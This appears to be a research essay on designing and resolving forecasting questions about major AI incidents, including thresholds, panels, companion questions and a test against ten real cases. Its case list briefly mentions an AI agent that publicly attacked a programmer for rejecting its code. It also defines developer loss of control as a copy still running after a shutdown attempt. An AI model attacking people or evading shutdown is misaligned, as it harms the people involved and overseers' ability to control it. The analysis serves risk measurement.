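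Bosse and colleagues estimate from this sample that the models resolve about 4.9% of questions wrongly, and that about 3.9% of the system's questions need to be annulled, roughly half the Metaculus rate. But they checked so few questions that the true annulment rate could be from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the system may be no better than Metaculus. The system had also discarded almost nine in ten of its draft questions, and the rest had deadlines within about three months. A question about an AI disaster by 2035 leaves much more time for problems to arise with its sources and definitions.

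Small error rates matter more for rare events. Suppose a model resolves 1,000 questions about different disasters, each with a 1% chance of happening, and gets 2% of the answers wrong. It would correctly report about 10 disasters and falsely report about 20, so two-thirds of its Yes answers would be wrong. A person should therefore check every Yes. Bosse and colleagues' expert needed 13 minutes per question, so checking all 30 would take about six and a half hours.

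### A clause that excluded a real restriction

LEAP's ninth survey asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both models.

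The ruling follows the wording, but it affects scores a lot. A forecast of 25% will score 0.06 if the question for 2028 resolves No, whereas it would have scored 0.56 if the directive had counted.

Many readers would have expected the directive to count, because the institute's summary gives the forecast as the chance that a major government "restricts an AI release", which could easily include cutting off access to a released model. That wording would probably fail the Metaculus check that a question's title matches its criteria.

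There is still a good argument for the narrow clause. Some forecasters who expected a later date had argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may publish it. The directive fits that view. If it had counted, those forecasters would have scored worse despite correctly predicting what kind of restriction would come first. A second question about any restriction on access would have captured the directive while keeping this distinction.

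### Strict wording or stated intent

Metaculus follows the written criteria whenever possible, because every forecaster can read them but can't know what else the author had in mind. But a policymaker who wants to know about missiles gains little from an accurate forecast of a press statement. Gil explains that if forecasters notice this mismatch, they forecast the literal question, and the policymaker gets an answer to the wrong one. If they don't notice, the policymaker gets a useful forecast but the forecasters get bad scores, as seems to have happened with the North Korean missile.

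The Manifold question about data centers shows how hard it can be to identify the intent. In April 2026, an airstrike in the war with Iran damaged a data center at Sharif University in Tehran that supported the country's national AI platform. According to its description, the question resolves Yes if an "AI-aligned datacenter is attacked", which arguably happened here, but its title requires an attack "to oppose AI development". The description also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has called for airstrikes on rogue data centers because he fears that AI will destroy humanity.

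One trader argued for Yes based on the literal description. Another thought the attackers only wanted to weaken Iran, and that a Yes would punish traders for knowing what Yudkowsky had meant. The author agreed that fear of AI had not motivated the strike, but said the strike had still opposed Iran's AI development, and asked for more arguments.

A reasonable compromise is to follow the criteria when they are clear and use the author's intent only when the criteria have two plausible readings. Under this rule, the missile contract and LEAP's question about releases would both still resolve No. It would settle the data center question only if the author had written down the intent beforehand, for example by stating that the question was about attackers who object to AI in general. Gil sees a case for deliberately leaving a question somewhat ambiguous when a precise rule would probably miss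 the point, provided forecasters trust the person who will interpret the question.

### Answers between Yes and No

If neither reading is clearly right, the resolver can annul the question, but forecasters then get no score for their work. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends resolving to a percentage instead, such as "75% YES". We could do the same with Brier scores by averaging the scores for YES and NO, weighted by that percentage. A forecast of 80% would then score 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.19.

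A trader asked for *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* to resolve to a percentage if a disaster was borderline, because annulling a question takes back any profits traders have made on it. The question's author was willing to consider 50% but thought finer percentages would be too subjective. That concern is fair, because two resolvers who agree that a chatbot was partly to blame for a disaster could still choose 30% and 70%.

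Forecasters can also protect themselves by betting that a question will be annulled. Gil notes that the prediction market Augur sold contracts that paid out if a question turned out to be invalid, so a high price was a sign that the wording was faulty. But in an early version of Augur, scammers made money by writing invalid questions on purpose. Polymarket has instead paid people hundreds of dollars to find flaws in its criteria.

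### Secret reports, slow investigations and changing rules

Companies have to report some AI incidents to regulators, but the public may never see the reports. If a question asks whether any developer will lose control of a model, and the only evidence is in a confidential file, the resolver will probably answer No for the same reason that Tradesports did.

A question about secret events may also have no proper way to resolve No. Metaculus once asked whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million, such as through hacking or fraud. A news report could have proved that this had happened, but proving that it hadn't would have taken an enormous amount of research, so Metaculus didn't score the question. If such questions could only resolve Yes or be annulled, forecasters would do best to enter 100% whatever they believed, because they would be scored only if the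 event happened. A question about AI incidents can avoid this by stating that it resolves No if no public evidence appears by a certain date, but forecasters then also have to predict whether the incident will stay secret.

Investigations can also take longer than a question allows. The Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI has published its full technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and that METR and Redwood Research have published an independent investigation. The Center's newsletter had already covered the attack in its two previous editions. Anyone who had to resolve a question after the first news stories would have lacked both reports.

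The RAND Forecasting Initiative question required the attack, the reports of AI's role and the attribution to a state all to come before July 1, 2026, the day it resolved. An attack in June that investigators attributed in August would not have counted. A question can instead set one deadline for the event and another, perhaps two years later, for the evidence. Forecasters would wait longer for their scores, but the resolver would be less likely to rely on an early finding that later changes, as Fukushima's first ratings did.

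Database editors may change their rules while a question is open. If the AI Incident Database stopped listing near misses, its count would fall even if AI systems were no safer. Quoting the old definition in the question would help, as it does with laws, but the resolver would then have to apply it to new events instead of the editors.

The largest disasters would prevent anyone from collecting on a bet. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe, and in half of those cases nobody survives to pay or be paid. A bettor who cares only about money will ignore those cases. That leaves a 10% chance of a catastrophe with a payout and an 80% chance of no catastrophe, so a contract that pays $1 if there is a catastrophe is worth 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or about 11 cents. A market that worked perfectly would show an 11% chance of catastrophe when the real chance was 20%. We could avoid this by paying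 forecasters to predict the risk estimate a panel will give in 2030, before any catastrophe happens, but they would then have to predict the panel's mistakes as well.

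## A worked definition, tested on cases

A question writer could settle the cause, the event, the harm and the evidence along these lines. The question is only an illustration.

**Will an AI incident cause harm equivalent to at least 100 deaths before January 1, 2032?** Forecasters also give separate probabilities for thresholds of 1,000 and 10,000.

- **AI.** The system learned the harmful behavior from data. Fixed rules that programmers wrote don't count.
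- **Cause.** AI caused an accident if a competent person doing the same job, or the method that AI replaced, would probably have avoided the harm. AI caused deliberate harm if the people responsible probably couldn't have done half as much without it. Human approval of the AI's decision makes no difference.
- **One incident.** This is all the harm from one fault, or from one coordinated group of people, in any 90 days between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2031. A fault is something that a single correction would fix.
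- **Amount of harm.** Each death counts as 1, and so does each $10 million of losses in 2026 dollars. Deaths count if they happen within 180 days of the injury.
- **Losses.** Damaged property, lost output, stolen money, repairs and emergency services count. Falls in share prices, fines, legal damages and distress don't.
- **Sources.** Official investigations come first, then independent technical reports, then news stories that describe their evidence. A company's claims about its own AI need outside confirmation.
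- **Panel.** An accident investigator, an epidemiologist, an insurance loss expert and two AI researchers vote and publish their reasons. None of them may work for an AI company or bet on the result.
- **Dates.** The panel gives a provisional answer on July 1, 2032 and a final one on January 1, 2034, and only the final one affects scores. Without public evidence of enough harm, the answer is No. If the harm may have been large enough but fewer than three members can agree on AI's role, it is Ambiguous.

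### Reasons for the rules

The rule about learning from data excludes older control software such as MCAS. Comparing AI with a competent person prevents every accident from being blamed on AI once AI is part of everything. For attacks, the rule bases its test on half the harm because a separate test at each threshold could give absurd results. Suppose attackers kill 1,200 people and would have killed 200 without AI. They needed AI to reach 1,000 deaths but not to reach 100, so with separate tests the question would resolve Yes at the higher threshold and No at the lower one.

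Ninety days is long enough for a faulty medical system to do its damage but too short for scattered taxi crashes to add up to a disaster. The single-correction requirement stops a resolver from grouping unrelated crashes under a cause as broad as "bad judgment". The 180-day limit leaves time to count slow deaths from poisoning, and the last death that could count would occur three days before the provisional answer.

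The thresholds rise in tenfold steps so that forecasts show how quickly a forecaster thinks the risk falls as disasters get larger. The rate of $10 million per death is close to the figure the US government uses for road safety. It also matches an earlier draft of SB 53, which, according to a California State Assembly analysis, defined catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Because the rate is the same at every threshold, a scorer can add deaths and losses into one total.

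Lost output counts because it can be most of the cost of a cyberattack. Drops in share prices don't count because they can happen when a competitor's product works well. A California State Assembly summary of SB 53 lists the same exclusion. Official investigators come first because they can often demand evidence that others can't get. The panel covers the main kinds of evidence, has an odd number of members to avoid ties, and publishes its reasons so that forecasters can check whether it followed the rules. The final date gives investigators two years after the last possible incident.

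The question doesn't fully pass the clairvoyance test. A clairvoyant could count the deaths but couldn't say what a competent person would have done, so the panel has to make that judgment.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, tested a different kind of definition on real cases. Their aim was to decide when an AI incident needs an international response, which isn't the same as deciding whether it was a major one. From 27 candidates they chose eight criteria, which officials apply in order:

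1. Did AI help cause the incident? If not, discard it.
2. Is the AI system in scope?
3. Did AI give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal a dangerous model's weights, or did a developer lose control? If so, escalate immediately.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together.
5. Did any one kind of harm reach Level 4 or 5 on MIT's severity scale? If so, escalate.
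6. Do countries need to work together to stop harm from spreading across borders? If so, escalate.
7. Does permanent harm in one country have consequences for others? If so, escalate.
8. Was it a near miss that would have reached Level 4 or 5 and could happen elsewhere? If so, issue an alert. If not, discard it.

For the fourth criterion, "recent" means about 30 days if the incidents share a technical cause, such as the same model. It means 60 days if they involve the same use of AI, and 90 days if different models independently develop the same bad behavior.

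Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents. They escalated five, put two on alert and discarded three. One of the escalated incidents, a Russian effort to plant propaganda in AI training data, is part of another, so the sample contains only nine separate incidents.

The decision to discard one of the incidents is hard to reconcile with the criteria. The Israeli military reportedly used AI systems to choose targets in Gaza, with about 20 seconds of human review for each, though the military disputes this description. Gomez and colleagues estimated the severity at Level 5 but discarded the case because it was military. Yet they explain that the second criterion excludes no domains. If they had followed that explanation, they would have escalated six incidents and discarded two.

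The paper also gives two accounts of a Chinese spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. One passage says that the campaign crossed a "red line", but the detailed results say that it met none of the conditions for immediate escalation, because Anthropic kept control of its model and stopped the campaign. In those results, the case was escalated because the researchers rated its severity at Level 4.

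### Triggers that wait for confirmed harm

Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A developer may know that the weights were stolen but not what the thief does with them, and a hospital treating the victims may not know that AI was involved. Gomez and colleagues argue that developers should have to report such events before anyone confirms harm, because they hold most of the early evidence and have the least incentive to share it. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) suggests working out who can observe each stage of an incident before deciding what should trigger a report.

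One of their examples, a school shooting in British Columbia, doesn't fit well. OpenAI had earlier closed the shooter's ChatGPT account over violent activity but had not told the police, because the case fell short of its internal threshold for a credible and imminent threat. The example shows the harm that waiting can do, but the eight criteria would not have helped. Gomez and colleagues discarded the case because ChatGPT was a possible source of warning and did not cause the shooting.

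Under the framework, officials who can't yet tell whether harm is permanent should assume the worst case that fits the evidence. Gomez and colleagues take this idea from environmental economics. If a forest might never grow back, there is value in not cutting it down until we know more. Likewise, an official who downgrades an incident too early may lose the chance to contain it.

Assuming the worst case makes sense for an alarm, but a forecasting question resolved that way would count disasters that never happened. If 20 incidents each have a 10% chance of turning out to be major, emergency planners can reasonably treat them all as major, but resolving all 20 that way would give about 18 wrong answers. The illustrative question is therefore resolved only after the investigations.

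### Legal terms that nobody can test in time

To use the EU AI Act's clause on fundamental rights as a trigger, a developer would have to list all the relevant obligations, decide what infringes each one, and find signs of infringement in its own data. Few companies could do this during an emergency. "Serious harm to a person's health" is also hard to use as a trigger, because the developer usually can't see what happened to the person.

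Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance and trying them out on real cases. For example, regulators could investigate a recruitment system whenever it rejects equally qualified applicants from one ethnic group at least 20% more often than others over 10,000 applications. The researchers acknowledge that regulators could miss incidents that break the law if they rely only on numbers. A system could discriminate against a small group and never reach 10,000 applications.

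The illustrative question also has untestable terms, such as "competent" and "probably". They cause fewer problems in a forecasting question because the panel has years to work out what they mean. But forecasters have to guess how the panel will interpret them. It would help forecasters if the panel practiced on old cases and published its reasons before forecasting begins.

### Psychological harm that never reached Level 4

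Two of the escalated incidents caused mainly psychological harm: the sexualized images that Grok made of real people, and the effect of chatbots on vulnerable users. Gomez and colleagues found that both reached Level 3 in several categories of harm, but neither reached Level 4 in any category. The framework had no way to combine the ratings. The researchers escalated both incidents because the harm crossed borders, and concluded that the severity test is "essentially non-functional" for this kind of harm.

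The main reason is that the Level 4 thresholds are designed for tangible outcomes. Distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity don't fit any of them. The scale also doesn't account for who the victims are. One analysis found that nearly 10% of the Grok content it recovered showed minors in sexual activities, but this didn't raise the rating.

Adding up the levels wouldn't solve the problem, because Mylius, who developed the rating tool, doesn't claim that a level in one category is equivalent to the same level in another. Three level 3 ratings in different categories therefore have no clear combined meaning. Ratings might be higher under the MIT AI Risk Repository's newer categories for psychological harm and child sexual exploitation.

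The ratings also depend on who gives them, and the researchers say that other assessors might reach different answers. Even within the paper, the ratings are inconsistent. The detailed results put the chatbot case at Level 4 when the harm to all users is combined, which conflicts with the paper's main finding. They put the Grok case at Level 3, but another passage puts it at Level 4 or 5 in aggregate.

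### The same incidents under the illustrative question

All ten incidents began before 2027, so they couldn't count. Ignoring the dates, these are the likely answers at the lowest threshold:

| Incident | Gomez and colleagues | Illustrative question | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese spying campaign using Claude | Escalate | No | No known deaths, and stolen secrets are hard to price |
| Grok's sexualized images | Escalate | No | Distress and loss of privacy don't count |
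| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | No | The company fixed it before any known misuse |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | No | Nobody has shown that one fault caused 100 deaths in 90 days |
| AI agent that publicly attacked a programmer for rejecting its code | Alert | No | It harmed one person's reputation |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin in India | Discard | No | Police stopped it, and nobody has confirmed that AI helped |
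| Israeli military targeting | Discard | Ambiguous | The alleged death toll is high, but outsiders can't verify AI's role |
| Warning signs before the Canadian school shooting | Discard | No | ChatGPT didn't cause the shooting |
| Russian influence campaign | Escalate | No | No known deaths or large losses |
| Russian propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | No | No known deaths or large losses |

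The question therefore resolves No in nine cases, including every incident that the researchers escalated, and Ambiguous in one. It doesn't count harm to privacy, dignity or public debate, however many people suffer it. Lowering the threshold to ten deaths wouldn't help, because most of these incidents killed nobody. If such incidents became ten times as common, the question could still resolve No every time.

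The military case shows a different weakness, because it may be the deadliest of the ten but forecasters would get no score for it. Excluding military uses would make the question easier to resolve, but it could then miss the largest AI disasters. *California SB 53* (2025) has a partial exclusion of this kind, which leaves the lawful activity of the federal government out of its definition of catastrophic risk.

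Most of the incidents were serious because of what they could have led to, or because they affected many people a little. Security researchers got into the Moltbook database in less than three minutes. It held about 1.5 million tokens that could give access to AI agents' accounts, and some of those agents had permission to use financial accounts. Thieves would have had to steal an average of about $670 per token to reach $1 billion.

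The chatbot case is scored No as much for lack of evidence as for lack of harm, and the true answer might even be Yes. Roughly 560,000 ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. If a single fault in ChatGPT led to the death of one in 5,600 of them within 90 days, that would be 100 deaths.

We can't use these results to estimate how often major AI incidents happen, because Gomez and colleagues chose the ten cases to cover different kinds of risk. A list of the ten most expensive AI accidents might have produced several Yeses.

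### A companion question about events before harm

The illustrative question needs company. One companion could be:

**Before January 1, 2032, will someone steal the unpublished weights of a frontier model, or will a developer lose control of one, whether or not anybody gets hurt?**

Theft means that someone has a complete, working copy without the developer's permission. Loss of control means that the developer tries to stop a running system and at least one copy is still running 24 hours later. By January 1, 2034, the developer or a government must confirm the event, or independent investigators must establish it from the system's records. "Frontier model" would have the meaning SB 53 gives it as of January 1, 2027.

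The question needs its own test for loss of control because the existing frameworks don't supply one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) matches kinds of incidents to suitable responses but doesn't cover how to detect and verify them. Detection isn't guaranteed even for ordinary failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

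California law requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to let developers and the public report critical safety incidents. These reports would make a poor resolution source because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, the law doesn't require anyone to publish them. Even a published count would leave out a theft that hadn't hurt anyone, which this companion is meant to capture.

The investigators also need records to examine. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of two incidents involving autonomous AI agents, argues that AI companies, cloud providers and regulators should agree in advance on what to report, what evidence to keep and who can see it. The proposal is modeled on emergency planning, in which Israeli and Jordanian responders developed a joint procedure for earthquakes. Without such an agreement, a company could delete the records before anyone asked for them, and the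 question might resolve No even though a real loss of control had occurred.

None of the ten incidents would resolve this companion question as Yes. The Moltbook tokens gave access to accounts, not to a model's weights. The agent that attacked the programmer acted on its own, but Gomez and colleagues judged that its developer could still have intervened. A forecaster could therefore give this question a low probability without denying that agents misbehave.

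### A companion question about a rate

Another companion could track harm that is always present, since a standing condition has no single event to predict. Mengesha and colleagues' template gives a question such as this:

**Among conversations in which US users tell one of the three most popular chatbots about suicidal thoughts, in how many per 1,000 will the chatbot encourage those thoughts or fail to discourage them in 2029?**

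To get a yes/no answer, forecasters could predict whether the rate will be at least 25% higher than in 2028. Independent auditors would review a random sample of 10,000 such conversations from each year, using the same written instructions. If the rate rose from 8% to 10%, the difference would be about five times the typical sampling error, so chance would be unlikely to explain it.

Finding the conversations is harder. If 0.15% of users have one such conversation each week, in line with OpenAI's estimate, the auditors would need to screen a week of chats from about 6.7 million people to find 10,000. Only the companies could do this, and many users would object to strangers reading the conversations it found, even with names removed.

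If the companies refused, annulling the question would be better than guessing. Mengesha and colleagues follow a similar rule when no reliable figures exist. They decline to classify the trend if experts' plausible range for the amount of harm spans more than a factor of 100.

The same template works for some of the other incidents. Forecasters could predict how many of every million images that Grok posts will sexualize a real person. For the Russian propaganda, NewsGuard found that ten major chatbots repeated the false stories 33% of the time. Forecasters could predict the result if NewsGuard repeats the test. The spying campaign would remain outside the set because it has no obvious rate, since spies don't reveal how often they try.

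### The cost of asking more than one question

The set has five yes/no questions. Three are about thresholds, one is about events before harm, and one is about a rate. Answering them takes a forecaster longer than giving a p(doom), but resolving them takes far more work. The panel would need 20 working days in total if each of its five members spent two days on each of the two resolution dates. Reviewing 10,000 chatbot conversations at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours for each year.

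Using more questions also raises the chance that at least one will be annulled. If each of the five had an 8% chance of being annulled, like the average Metaculus question, and annulments were independent, there would be a 34% chance of losing at least one. The five questions are not five separate tests of a forecaster, because a single disaster that killed 20,000 people would resolve all three threshold questions Yes.

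Forecasting several levels of harm also has drawbacks for readers. MIT FutureTech's chart of experts' forecasts for different levels of harm from AI has 24 rows and 120 probabilities. It is far more informative than a single number, but it is too much to remember. People who want to alarm or reassure the public can quote whichever number suits them.

An index could combine the answers into one number, but someone would have to decide how many stolen models are as bad as one death. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing a threshold involves a value judgment, because it determines which harms institutions attend to. With separate questions, readers can weigh the harms themselves.

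Some people seem to want the extra detail. In a survey by Mengesha and colleagues, 95% of 44 people working on AI risk and safety said they would use other people's estimates of trends in AI harm if the methods were sound. But 29 of them had taken part in interviews for the project, so they were probably more interested than most.

A single number can hide the disagreement that matters most. Suppose two forecasters both give a 20% chance of harm equivalent to at least 100 deaths, but one gives a 10% chance of harm equivalent to at least 10,000 deaths and the other gives 0.1%, a hundredfold difference. A newspaper with room for one number could print the chance of harm equivalent to at least 1,000 deaths, along with the deadline and a link to the other four numbers.
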